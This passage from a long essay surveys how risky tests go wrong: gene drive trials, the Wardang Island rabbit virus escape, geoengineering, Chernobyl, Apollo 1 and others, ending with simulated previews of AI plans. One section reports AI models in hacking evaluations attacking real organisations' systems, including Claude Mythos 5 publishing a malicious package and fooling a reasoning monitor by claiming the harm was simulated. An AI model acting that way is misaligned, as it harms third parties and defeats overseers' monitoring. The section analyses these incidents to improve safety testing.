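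Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objects that they counted many uncertain risks as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as facts. The Scientific Alliance, an advocacy group, complains in an article on Cambridge Network that the definition leaves out scares that led to no regulation. For instance, it classes the false claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism as an unregulated alarm, although vaccination rates in Britain fell. From the environmental side, Meynen (2013), in *Late lessons from early warnings*, recommends the agency's report but criticizes it for studying hazards in separate chapters.

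Cox's objection is serious. The count of four false alarms also leaves out the 32 undecided cases. If all 32 proved harmless and regulators had acted on each, there would be 36 false alarms. The 88 cases also aren't a random sample of precautionary decisions, so we can't use them to estimate what share of such decisions are mistaken.

Acting on a false alarm can do harm. The swine flu programme cost more than $100 million in federal money, plus $83 million in compensation, and the vaccine's side effects killed some people. The programme was a precaution, but it was itself a very fast rollout. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the flu returned, but officials thought distributing it would then take too long.

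Acting on warnings can be worthwhile even if most of them are false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 new products cause serious delayed harm, and that reviewers flag 16 of these along with 98 harmless ones. Only 14% of the warnings are correct, but blocking every flagged product is still worthwhile if allowing a harmful product does more than about six times as much harm to society as losing a harmless one. This condition is hard to meet for a vaccine that might stop an epidemic, since losing it could do great harm, but easy to meet for DES, which had no known benefit after the trials of the early 1950s.

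## Phased testing of technologies that spread or cannot be undone

A pilot normally ends when its organisers stop it. But if they are testing something that reproduces, such as a virus or a genetically modified insect, it may keep spreading after they stop, and a small trial can become a full release. Gene drive researchers have planned for this problem in unusual detail.

### How a gene drive spreads

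An animal that carries one copy of a genetic change normally passes it to half its offspring. A gene drive is a genetic change that more than half of the offspring inherit. Most recent designs use CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. When a mosquito inherits the drive from only one parent, the drive cuts the matching chromosome from the other parent. The cell often repairs the cut by copying the matching stretch of the intact chromosome, which includes the drive. If this happens in the cells that make eggs or sperm, nearly all the mosquito's offspring inherit the drive.

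Let *q* be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all copies of that gene in the population. Let *c* be the conversion rate, the chance that the drive copies itself in an animal that inherited it from one parent. If animals mate at random and the drive has no fitness cost (it doesn't reduce survival or fertility), a share *q*² of them inherit it from both parents and 2*q*(1 − *q*) from one. Animals in the second group pass it on with probability (1 + *c*)/2 instead of one half, so the frequency in the next generation is

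q² + 2q(1 − q)(1 + c)/2 = q + cq(1 − q).

An ordinary gene has a conversion rate (*c*) of zero, so its frequency stays the same. With a rate of 0.95, a drive that starts at 1% rises to 1.9%, 3.7%, 7.2%, 13.5%, 25%, 42% and then 65% in seven generations, or less than a year for a malaria mosquito. Releasing a tenth as many insects would delay the drive by only about three generations, because its frequency almost doubles each generation while it is rare.

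Researchers want to fight malaria with gene drives that would either shrink the mosquito population, for example by making females infertile, or leave the mosquitoes alive but unable to transmit the parasite.

### The phases and the evidence for each gate

Both the National Academies' *Gene Drives on the Horizon* (2016) and the World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes* (2021), recommend testing in phases:

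| Phase | Setting | Evidence needed to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Indoor cages | The change works and stays stable over generations, and a risk assessment supports going outdoors |
| Confined field trial | Large outdoor cages, or an isolated place such as an island | The insects survive, mate and behave as expected in natural conditions |
| Staged open release | A series of larger trials | First a fall in the mosquitoes' ability to spread disease, then fewer infections in people |
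| Wide use | A national or regional programme | Continued monitoring of safety and effectiveness |

Each step also needs approval from regulators and agreement from local communities. The National Academies add a preparatory phase in which researchers set their thresholds. In one hypothetical example, the drive must reach more than 95% of the target species and reduce its population by more than 60% within a year of release. Interbreeding with related species must also stay below 1% over ten generations.

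These phases work well for modified insects that die out after a release, but not for gene drives that can spread from a handful of insects, because a few escapees from an outdoor cage could establish the drive in the wild. Where the target species lives nearby, WHO therefore treats an outdoor cage as the first stage of release and expects later testing to be a series of expanding releases without sharp boundaries between them.

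The most important decision then comes before the mosquitoes leave the laboratory. Regulators have to make it from indoor experiments, surveys of the proposed site and mathematical models, so they must settle on paper much of what a field trial would normally test. WHO cites a proposed standard for this decision, which calls for a well-reasoned case that the mosquitoes will do no more harm to human health than unmodified ones, and no more harm to the ecosystem than existing methods of mosquito control.

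A second gene drive might one day overwrite the first, but when the National Academies reviewed the idea, researchers had shown it only in the laboratory. The second drive would leave the DNA-cutting machinery in the population and would have to spread through the wild as successfully as the first, so overwriting a drive isn't comparable to rolling back software.

### Escape from an isolated site

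Isolating a trial may not be enough. Noble, Adlam and colleagues (2018), in *Current CRISPR gene drive systems are likely to be highly invasive*, modelled drives that alter a population without shrinking it. They included two factors that the simple formula leaves out: a drive can have a fitness cost, and a cell sometimes repairs the cut without copying the drive, which usually leaves a resistant gene that the drive can't cut again. Some articles had suggested that this resistance would stop an accidental release from spreading.

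In a large population, a rare drive tends to spread if

f(1 + P) > 1,

where *f* is the fitness of animals with the drive compared with ordinary ones, and *P* is the conversion rate. Published drives had conversion rates from about 0.37 to 0.99. Even at 0.37, a drive can spread while reducing fitness by up to 27%. Resistance should eventually keep it from taking over completely, but by then it may have reached much of the population.

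Noble and colleagues also simulated five populations of 100 animals each and released 15 modified animals into one of them. With a moderate conversion rate, the drive was almost certain to invade another population even if only one animal moved between populations every two generations. They warned that drives released in the contained field trials the National Academies had tentatively endorsed could therefore spread by accident. They considered self-spreading drives best suited to goals such as malaria prevention, where people want to change every population of the species.

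The model is good evidence that an island is not automatically safe, but it can't give the risk for a particular island because it leaves out local ecology. It also doesn't cover drives that shrink populations, which might wipe out the local mosquitoes before any carrier leaves.

### The rabbit virus on Wardang Island

In 1995 a virus escaped from a trial on an Australian island. Rabbits were damaging Australia's farms and native plants, and the government wanted a new way to control them. *Rabbit calicivirus* (O'Brien and Thomas, 1998) describes how scientists imported the virus in 1991, after it had been killing rabbits across Europe and Asia. In a secure laboratory, it killed 98% of adult rabbits. The scientists also gave it to 33 other species and found no infection in any of them.

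In March 1995 researchers began trials on Wardang Island, 4 kilometres off South Australia, to see how the virus spread among wild rabbits. They built fenced pens around the warrens, checked the fences daily, and used insect traps and sprays. They already knew that insects could carry the virus.

Meat & Livestock Australia's research summary *Analysis of the Spread of Rabbit Calicivirus from Wardang Island* (1996) traces the escape to an experiment that began on 13 September. Warm weather a few days later made insects more active. On 24 September, traps just outside the quarantine area caught blowflies carrying the virus, but laboratory tests revealed this only afterwards. On 29 September staff found an infected rabbit outside the area. They poisoned and fumigated the island's rabbits and destroyed their warrens.

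From 12 October infected rabbits appeared on the nearby mainland. On 28 October the virus was found at Yunta, nearly 300 kilometres from the island. Samples from Yunta had the same genetic sequence as those from the island, while the sample from the nearby mainland differed slightly. The simplest explanation is that the virus travelled directly from the island to Yunta, and wind and insect movements in mid-October fit this. If so, a ring of traps on the nearest coast would not have contained it. *The Initial Impact of Rabbit Hemorrhagic Disease on European Rabbit Populations* (Mutze, Cooke and Alexander, 1998) reports that the disease reduced rabbit numbers at a site in the Flinders Ranges by 95% in November.

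*Rabbit calicivirus 1999*, an account by Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, says the virus's release had been planned for 1998. Ministers authorized the release in September 1996, when the virus had already been spreading on the mainland for almost a year, so they could speed its spread but no longer prevent it. The wild rabbit meat industry had virtually shut down by then. New Zealand's government decided in July 1997 not to introduce the virus, and people found it there the next month.

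The escape could have been much worse if the scientists had not first tested the virus on other species. They answered this question, the most important one for safety, in the laboratory while the virus was still contained. The island phase was meant to test how well the virus worked, which was less urgent, but it became the release when the virus escaped.

### Designs that make a trial easier to end

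Researchers can also build limits into the organism, using self-limiting modifications that become rarer once people stop releasing modified insects. In one design without a gene drive, daughters that inherit the modification die and sons survive. Each surviving carrier passes it to half his sons, so the share of males that carry it roughly halves every generation. After ten generations, that share has fallen by a factor of about 1,000.

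A "daisy drive" lasts longer. It splits the drive into a chain of parts, each of which helps the next one spread. The first part has no helper, so it gradually disappears. The second part then loses its helper and disappears too, and so on down the chain. How far the drive spreads before it stops depends on the length of the chain, how much the drive reduces the insects' fitness and how many insects migrate, so engineers can't be sure of its range in advance.

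Other designs spread only above a threshold frequency. In one type, offspring with one modified and one ordinary parent do worse than offspring of matched parents. When the modification is rare, its carriers mostly mate with ordinary insects, so the modification dies out. According to WHO, the threshold for such designs is probably 25% or higher. Champer, Kim and colleagues (2020) studied newer designs with a similar safeguard in *Performance analysis of novel toxin-antidote CRISPR gene drive systems*.

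Suppose the threshold is 25% and a village has 10,000 mosquitoes. Researchers have to release more than 3,300 modified mosquitoes to start the drive, whereas about 100 would bring a drive without a threshold to 1% of the population. A few modified mosquitoes that migrate to the next village have no lasting effect. If the drive has reached 60%, the researchers can still undo the trial by releasing about 14,000 ordinary mosquitoes to push it back to 25%, and somewhat more to make it die out, although the villagers may object to the extra mosquitoes.

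These limits make a drive less useful across a continent, because people have to keep releasing insects. But the limits suit conservation projects that target a species in only one country. Esvelt and Gemmell (2017), in *Conservation demands safe gene drive*, discuss New Zealand's plan to eliminate its rats, stoats and possums. The possums are native to Australia, so a drive that crossed the sea could destroy a species that Australians want to keep.

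A trial of a self-limiting version can show how the insects survive and mate in the wild. It gives much less information about long-term evolution or the effects of spreading across a continent, since the design prevents both. WHO suggests considering such a version as an intermediate step before the first trial of a self-spreading gene drive.

### Where field programmes stand

Target Malaria, an international research project, has worked in Burkina Faso since 2012. *Entomological lessons from the first release of genetically modified mosquitoes in Africa* reports that the project released sterile modified male mosquitoes in the village of Bana on 1 July 2019. The next step was a fertile strain, also without a gene drive, whose offspring are mostly male. The project had permits from the biosafety and environmental agencies, approval from an ethics committee and the agreement of local communities.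 ISAAA's *Burkina Faso Suspends Field Trials of GM Mosquito* (2025) reports that the project released 16,000 males in the village of Souroukoudingan on 11 August 2025.

A week later, according to Target Malaria, the authorities told the team to suspend all its work. On 22 August the research ministry announced that it had ended the project nationwide. APA News' *Burkina Faso ends flagship malaria project* reports that officials sealed the buildings holding modified mosquitoes and planned to destroy the remaining samples. Kupferschmidt (2025), in *After 'humiliating' raid, Burkina Faso halts 'gene drive' project to fight malaria*, describes a disinformation campaign before the shutdown and says the government cited a lack of public support and concerns about the research.

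Burkina Faso could stop this trial because the mosquitoes had no gene drive. If they had carried one that can spread from a small number of mosquitoes, sealing the laboratory a week after the release would probably have been too late. Communities and governments can change their minds within a week, so a trial that depends on their continuing consent has to use a technology that people can withdraw.

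Work continues in Tanzania and Djibouti. Tanzanian scientists have built a gene-drive mosquito, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026). allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against Malaria* (2026) describes their project, Transmission Zero, which aims to stop mosquitoes from carrying the malaria parasite. In Djibouti, a study will evaluate modified mosquitoes to inform larger trials, according to the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine's announcement, *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*.

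### The cost of waiting

In Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, the mosquito researcher Fredros Okumu argues that African countries should test gene drives themselves. Malaria killed an estimated 610,000 people in 2024. About 95% of the deaths were in Africa, according to allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026), and roughly three-quarters of those were children under five. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides, parasites are becoming less sensitive to drugs, and an invasive mosquito is spreading malaria in cities.

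When a release can't be reversed, waiting has a quasi-option value, which is the value of being able to learn more before deciding. But waiting also delays any benefits. Suppose, as an invented example, that a gene drive has a 20% chance of working and would then prevent a tenth of the roughly 600,000 malaria deaths each year. Each year of delay would then lead to an average of about 12,000 more deaths. If an extra year of indoor testing would avert a disaster that has a 1% chance of happening, the year is worth it only if the disaster would be at least as bad as 1.2 million deaths.

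On the other hand, other work against malaria would continue if gene drive research stopped. Okumu reports that malaria funding in 2024 was $3.9 billion, against a target of $9.3 billion. allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026) reports that recorded malaria deaths there fell from around 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, which the charity Malaria Consortium credits to the combined efforts of everyone working on malaria control. One good year doesn't prove that existing methods are enough, particularly as resistance grows. But the harm from delaying a drive is the number of deaths it would prevent beyond those that nets, drugs and vaccines can prevent, not the full 610,000.

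### Solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, most likely with tiny sulphate droplets sprayed into the stratosphere. The droplets fall out within a year or two, so stopping the spraying would end a trial. But a test small enough to be harmless is too small to show how the climate will respond.

*A Test for Geoengineering?* (Robock, Bunzl and colleagues, 2010) argues that spraying droplets into the atmosphere to reflect sunlight can't be fully tested without deploying it. A small test can show whether a nozzle makes droplets of the right size, but not how they grow when aircraft keep spraying into an existing cloud of droplets. Bigger droplets reflect less sunlight for their weight and fall out sooner. Natural variation in the weather would also hide the effect on climate unless the test were large and lasted about a decade. A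 test of that scale would amount to deployment and could disrupt rainfall and food production.

A rough calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose the average global temperature varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.1°C, and researchers compare *n* years of spraying with *n* years before it. To detect a cooling of Δ at twice the standard error, they need

n = 8 × (0.1/Δ)².

A cooling of 0.1°C takes eight years to detect, and a cooling of 0.01°C takes 800 years. This assumes that the years are independent and that nothing else is changing the climate, so detection is harder in practice. Regional rainfall varies much more than global temperature, and it matters more to farmers.

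MacMynowski, Keith and colleagues replied in *Can We Test Geoengineering?* (2011) that researchers can run a weaker or shorter test if they accept a less precise answer, and that any sensible deployment would begin gradually anyway. Other supporters of research point out that small outdoor experiments can measure particular processes, such as how particles affect ozone. Harvard researchers planned such an experiment, which would have released at most a couple of kilograms of material from a balloon, but abandoned it in 2024 after years of opposition.

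These replies are right about component tests, and climate models need the data. But they do little to answer Robock and colleagues' main point, because the effect on a region's harvests would still become clear only after years of large-scale intervention. Stopping also becomes more dangerous as the programme grows, because if it has been offsetting a lot of warming, the temperature will rise quickly when the spraying ends.

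### Mirror bacteria

Many scientists think that some technologies, such as mirror bacteria, should not be built even for testing. Many of the molecules in living things come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, and life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make some mirror proteins and pieces of mirror DNA.

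In *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* (2024), Adamala and 37 other scientists, some of whom had hoped to create mirror cells, recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe. Immune systems recognize many microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and so do the viruses that kill bacteria. A mirror bacterium might evade both and infect people, animals and plants. It might also find enough food, because some nutrients have no left- or right-handed form. The scientists thought making one was probably at least a decade away.

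An experiment with a live mirror bacterium would test these fears most directly, but it would also create the danger. The scientists also doubted that built-in safeguards, such as dependence on an artificial nutrient, would be reliable enough, since bacteria can mutate and somebody else could build a version without them. Researchers can test parts of the argument more safely by exposing immune cells to mirror proteins, or by measuring how well ordinary bacteria grow on nutrients that have no mirror form.

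The argument could be wrong, since it rests on inference about an organism that doesn't exist. Ting Zhu, a biochemist who makes mirror molecules, considers mirror life distant. He has warned against restricting research on the molecules, some of which could serve as longer-lasting drugs. But chemists can make them without a living mirror cell. A ban on the cells would therefore give up little, whereas a ban on gene drives could lead to many preventable deaths if they turn out to work against malaria.

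## Accidents caused by tests

Even a test of a familiar machine can cause the kind of accident its planners hoped to prevent. Testers often push a system into an unusual state or switch off part of its protection, and rely on something else, such as an emergency stop or an empty test site, to keep people safe. In several of the worst test accidents, that backup failed.

### The Chernobyl turbine test

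A nuclear reactor needs pumped cooling water even after it shuts down. At the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine, the backup diesel generators took more than 60 seconds to reach full speed after a loss of outside power, according to Loss Prevention Bulletin (2016). Engineers hoped that a turbine, which keeps spinning for a while after its steam stops, could power the pumps in the meantime. Unit 4 went into service in December 1983 without a test of this idea, and earlier attempts at the plant had failed.

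*The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes the next attempt. On 25 April 1986 operators disconnected the emergency cooling system, as the test plan required. The regional grid controller then asked for a postponement, so the reactor ran at half power for about 11 hours without that system. Shortly after midnight its power fell to 30 megawatts, for reasons that remain unclear. The operators withdrew almost all the control rods but could raise the power only to 200 megawatts. They went ahead with the test, although the plan called for 700 megawatts.

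The test began at 1:23:04. As the turbine slowed, so did the pumps it powered. More of the cooling water turned to steam, which in this reactor's condition made the nuclear reaction stronger. After 36 seconds an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Because of a design fault, control rods entering from their highest position at first strengthened the reaction near the bottom of the core. Three seconds later, alarms signalled that the power was rising too fast, and within seconds the reactor blew apart.

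The IAEA's advisers are not certain what started the surge, but they think the control rods probably played a decisive part. Engineers had discovered the fault in the rods at a Lithuanian plant in 1983, and the designers had told other plants about it but had not corrected it.

People still disagree about whether the written test plan was at fault. An article in the IAEA's bulletin lists the insufficiently examined plan among the accident's main causes. An article in Nuclear Engineering International counters that the plan's section on safety measures only looked blank, and that the staff had taken all the necessary measures. A Soviet commission found nothing wrong with the plan itself, but said its developers did not know how the reactor would behave and that it was wrong to treat the test as purely electrical. By the time the test started, the plan no longer described it. The IAEA's advisers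 most harshly criticise the staff's decision to change the test on the spot instead of stopping.

### Apollo 1

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts sat in an Apollo capsule on its launch pad for a simulated countdown. According to NASA's *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, the test was meant to show that the spacecraft worked without its cables to the ground. The crew planned to end with a practice emergency escape, which they had requested because a later test, with a fuelled rocket, would be hazardous.

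NASA did not class the January test as hazardous. It normally used that label for tests involving fuel, live explosives, high-pressure tanks and a few other dangers, but not for a cabin full of pure oxygen, in which many materials burn fiercely. Engineers had already filled the capsule with oxygen above atmospheric pressure four times, for a total of more than six hours, without a fire. But even if those were four independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the chance of a fire per test would be 53%.

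At 6:31 p.m. the crew reported a fire, probably started by an electrical arc. The rising pressure held the inner hatch shut, and the capsule ruptured about 15 seconds after the report. All three astronauts died. Rescuers had to open three hatches in smoke too dense for their gas masks, which protected only against toxic fumes.

NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, from the same review board, calls the test conditions "extremely hazardous". Because the planners had not recognized this, no fire, rescue or medical teams were standing by. After the accident, investigators closely reproduced the fire in a full-scale mock-up. Running the same experiment a year earlier could have revealed the danger without putting anyone at risk.

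### An airliner's check flight

In November 2008 the German airline XL Airways was returning a leased Airbus A320 to Air New Zealand. The lease required a check flight, which included a test of the system that prevents a stall. This system relies on sensors that measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. Three days before the flight, workers had rinsed the aircraft without properly covering the sensors, and water got into them.

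The Flight Safety Foundation summarizes the findings of the BEA, the French accident investigators. During the flight, the water froze and jammed two of the three sensors in their cruising positions. An air traffic controller refused the crew's first request for a test manoeuvre because they had not booked airspace for a test flight, and the crew had to improvise from then on. The captain decided to postpone or drop the low-speed check, then changed his mind when the aircraft came out of cloud.

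Airbus's manual allows this check only above about 10,000 feet. The crew began it at about 4,000 feet, while descending to land. The captain asked what speeds to expect, but the Air New Zealand pilot told him to pull back until the protection came on, which it never did. When the stall warning sounded, the captain applied full thrust, but the aircraft's automatic trim had moved the tail to its full nose-up setting. The extra thrust pushed the nose up further, and he could not bring it down. The aircraft hit the sea about a minute later, killing all seven people on board.

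*Hands across the sea* (2011), a paper by BEA investigators, says that the crew were demonstrating the protection rather than checking it. Anyone checking a safety system has to allow for it being broken. The manual told crews to expect such a fault and to decide beforehand how they would stop the check. But the two XL Airways pilots had no specific training for check flights, and Airbus published no guidance for airlines on such flights.

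### Two explosions

Planners can also know a test is dangerous and still underestimate the danger. On 1 March 1954, in a test code-named Castle Bravo, the United States detonated a new type of hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Brookings' *Castle Bravo* reports that the bomb's designers predicted a yield of five to six megatons (million tons of TNT). The actual yield was 15 megatons, because they had underestimated how much the lithium fuel would contribute.

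The planners of the Castle Bravo nuclear test relied on distance and on forecasts of wind and fallout to protect people on other islands, but within hours fallout reached several inhabited atolls. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, puts the number of overexposed islanders at about 665. The military had to urgently evacuate three atolls. According to the National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test*, the disaster helped start the movement that led to the 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests.

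Both the bomb's yield and the wind, which carried the fallout to the islands, contributed to the accident. Because one purpose of testing a new bomb is to find out how powerful it is, a safety plan for such a test has to work even if the predicted yield is badly wrong.

SpaceX did better at protecting people when a Starship exploded on its test stand in Texas on 18 June 2025, during preparations for a static fire to check that the engines were ready to fly. *SpaceX traces Starship test-stand explosion to failure of pressurized nitrogen tank* (Wall, 2025) reports that the rocket blew up before the engines ignited. The initial analysis pointed to a tank of nitrogen gas near the nose, so the fault was probably not in the engines. The explosion started several fires and damaged the site, but it injured no one because people were clear of it. Unlike a hatch or automatic stall protection, clearing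 the test site protects people without anyone having to predict which part will fail.

### AI models that reached real systems

AI companies test whether their models can break into computers to learn what safeguards to add before release. In a "capture-the-flag" exercise, a model has to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped from such a test and entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then searched its own records.

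Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs. In six of them, Claude models entered the real systems of three organizations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, the test machines were connected to the internet without either company knowing. Claude models used this existing connection, whereas OpenAI's models had broken out of a closed environment.

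Anthropic had also turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. This is standard in such tests, which measure what a model could do without safeguards, but it left isolation from the internet as the main protection. The instructions added to the risk by giving the models a false reason to treat real systems as part of the exercise and by leaving out which systems were off limits.

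The models responded in different ways to evidence that their targets were real. One recognized that it was attacking a real company and continued, apparently assuming that the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 real systems installed it. An internal research model stopped when it realized its target was real. The two organizations that Anthropic initially managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

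In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) revised this view, attributing them to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection. Anthropic's researchers had replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also reported a fourth incident, from January, that its first search had missed.

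Researchers find it hard to test for this problem safely. In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation. So the experiment can't show how often they would do the same on the real internet.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began the review. It has since added monitors that can block a model's actions as they happen, set requirements for outside firms, and given the evaluation organization METR access to investigate. Live monitoring could have made a large difference, since each run lasted 10 to 34 hours. But monitors can be fooled. Anthropic tried out another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, and it missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted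 the model's reasoning that the harm was simulated.

Other companies had similar accidents. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had entered real systems.

Some tests need live internet access. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in a test, and the model then took unauthorized actions. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic described further unintended actions on real websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. It called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The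 suspension makes the tests safer but less like real use.

### Causes in common

Switching off a safeguard mattered more in some cases than in others. The IAEA's advisers believe that disconnecting Chernobyl's emergency cooling did not affect the accident. By contrast, Anthropic found that the safeguards on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

People also judged how dangerous a test was by what it left out. The Apollo rocket had no fuel, the Chernobyl test seemed to concern only electrical equipment, and the hacking exercises had fictional targets. These descriptions were accurate but incomplete, and they drew attention away from the oxygen in the Apollo capsule, the reactor at Chernobyl and the internet connection in the hacking exercises.

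Improvisation contributed to the Chernobyl and A320 accidents, in which crews under pressure to finish went ahead in conditions that the instructions did not allow for. It played no obvious part in Anthropic's incidents, which happened in routine tests.

The most common problem was that nobody had checked a protection under the conditions of the test. At Chernobyl and on the A320, even trying to stop made things worse. Containment can fail in the same way, as it did when the rabbit virus escaped from Wardang Island.

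### What accident reports leave out

Investigators write long reports about tests that kill people but rarely write any about tests that go well, so the cases here can't show how often tests cause accidents or how much a particular practice raises the risk. For example, NASA issued a 209-page revision of the Apollo procedure the evening before the test. The review board concluded that the revision did not contribute to the accident. Without records of harmless tests, nobody can tell whether such late revisions were unusual.

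Anthropic's search is a partial exception because it also covered uneventful runs. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. But the company has not said how many of the 141,006 runs had an open connection. If only 600 did, the rate among them would be one in 100.

First explanations can also be wrong, especially when they come from the organization responsible. In 1986 Soviet officials blamed Chernobyl's operators almost entirely, and the IAEA's advisers found this plausible. Six years later the advisers put much more weight on the reactor's design. Anthropic at first blamed mainly the test environment, but less than two months later it blamed the models as well.

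These accidents also do not prove that the tests should never have taken place. Chernobyl's Unit 4 had been running for more than two years without anyone knowing whether, in a power failure, its slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators took over. Cancelling the test would have left that question open.

### Reviewing a test plan

A test plan is itself a design, so experts can review it before anyone carries it out. They can ask what will protect people if the thing under test fails, and how the testers know that this protection works. For these accidents, some fairly cheap checks might have helped:

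| Protection | A check before the test |
|---|---|
| Chernobyl's emergency shutdown | Ask the reactor's designers how the rods behave at low power with almost all of them withdrawn |
| Escape from the Apollo capsule | Start a fire in an empty mock-up filled with oxygen |
| Distance from Castle Bravo | Forecast the fallout for several times the expected yield and for other winds |
| The A320's stall protection | Work out the speed at which it should act, and agree to stop if it has not acted by then |
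| Isolation of Anthropic's test machines | Try to reach a harmless outside address from each machine |

Reviewers should also ask what would end the test early. The IAEA's advisers say that if a procedure doesn't work, the staff should stop and follow a process agreed in advance for evaluating any changes. The Apollo board recommended that no test begin until everyone involved has received any major changes to the procedure. Such rules slow tests, and people may be tempted to break them when a delay is expensive. It helps if the person who can stop the test is not responsible for finishing it on time.

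Reviewing a test plan, like reviewing a design, can miss dangers that the reviewers don't know about or don't take seriously. NASA and its contractor formally reviewed the Apollo procedure before approving it in December 1966, and neither recognized the danger of the oxygen. A review at Chernobyl could have caught the fault in the control rods only if it had included someone who knew about the 1983 discovery and took it seriously. The reactor's designers already knew about this fault and had not fixed it, so the IAEA's advisers seem too confident when they say that a proper independent review would surely have exposed the design faults.

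## Trial runs of plans written by AI

AI systems now write plans as well as check them, and reviewers may not be able to follow all the reasoning behind a plan. Reviewers can still carry out part of the plan to see whether it works. This is a good way to catch failures that appear quickly and do little harm, but a capable planner may produce plans that do well in the trial and badly afterwards.

### Previewing a day's driving

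In *DynaDrive-Bench*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared plans on paper with the same plans in action. Each plan covered a day's driving, such as taking a parent to a hospital appointment, stopping at a supermarket and getting home with enough fuel for the next day's commute. Their simulator, LivingCity, played out each day minute by minute on a real city's road map, with traffic jams, crashes, full car parks and last-minute requests from the user. They simulated 144 difficult days in 12 cities.

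A search program made the best fixed plan it could from each day's forecasts. All 144 plans worked on paper, but 113 (78.5%) worked when LivingCity ran them. Of the 31 failures, 21 were missed appointments and six left too little energy for the next day. These plans did not come from a language model, and the researchers chose stressful days, so the figure doesn't show how often AI plans fail in ordinary use.

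Eight language-model agents then managed the same days, making decisions as they went. A finished day scored 100 if its combined total of time, lateness and money was no higher than that of a reference plan made with full knowledge of the day's events. Every 10% above the reference plan's total halved the score, and an unfinished day scored zero. The agents averaged 34.6.

Next, the researchers gave the agents a tool for previewing their plans. An agent could write up to four plans, and the tool ran each one to the end of the day in a copy of LivingCity, using only forecasts and events the agent could already know about. It then recommended the cheapest plan that finished the day. All eight agents improved, and their average score rose to 48.2.

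The agents gained more from running plans than from reasoning about them. For two agents, the researchers also tried replacing the preview with the agent's own written predictions:

| Agent | No preview | Own predictions | Simulated preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.5 | 34.0 | 44.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 29.6 | 24.1 | 37.5 |

This was a favourable case for simulation, because the preview and the test ran on the same program. The preview lacked the day's surprises, such as unannounced road closures, but used the same rules for traffic, queues and fuel use as the test. No simulator matches a real city this closely. The tool also ranked plans with the formula that set the final score, although previews without the formula's weights still produced over half of the average gain.

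Previews also had drawbacks. They made the agents' input 1.7 to 3.3 times as long. GPT-6 Sol, the best agent without previews, left home later when it used them. It then arrived on time for 75% of fixed appointments instead of 93%, and left four days unfinished instead of one. When the researchers forced it to follow the tool's recommendations, it scored 40.6, compared with 50.7 without previews, because it chose better departure times than the tool recommended. Always letting the simulator override the planner can therefore make plans worse.

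### Lights that were still on

A simulated trial run is less reliable when the real world works differently from the simulator. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a home with smart lights by looking for false clearances, where a plan passes the trial but fails in real use.

All 240 trials of switching a light on or off passed in a simulator. When the trials were run on real lights, camera footage showed that 42 failed because a light that should have been off was still on when the software was due to check it, a fraction of a second after the command. Once the lights had settled, they were in the right state in all 240 trials, so the simulator predicted the final state correctly but missed the delay. The delay is harmless for a light, but it could matter if the next step in a plan is safe only when a heater is already off.

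The researchers also compared a second simulator with 160 of the stored results. Its clock was too coarse for the shortest delay, so it could evaluate only 120 of them. It passed all 120, though the camera had recorded failures in 21. The two simulators gave the same result in every case that both could evaluate. Requiring a pass from both would have cut the failure rate among approved trials from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only by excluding the trials with the shortest delay, which failed more often.

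Tests at two other sites found no false clearances in what the devices reported or in the final state of the lights. However, the cameras there could not time events within a second, so those tests could not have detected the brief failures. The 42 failures in 240 trials came from one home and are a poor guide to how often a simulator misleads elsewhere.

### Making the proteins that an AI designs

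Biologists can test many AI designs at once by making them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed with the company's models bound to five targets. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins meant to attach to a target protein. Specialist models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test.

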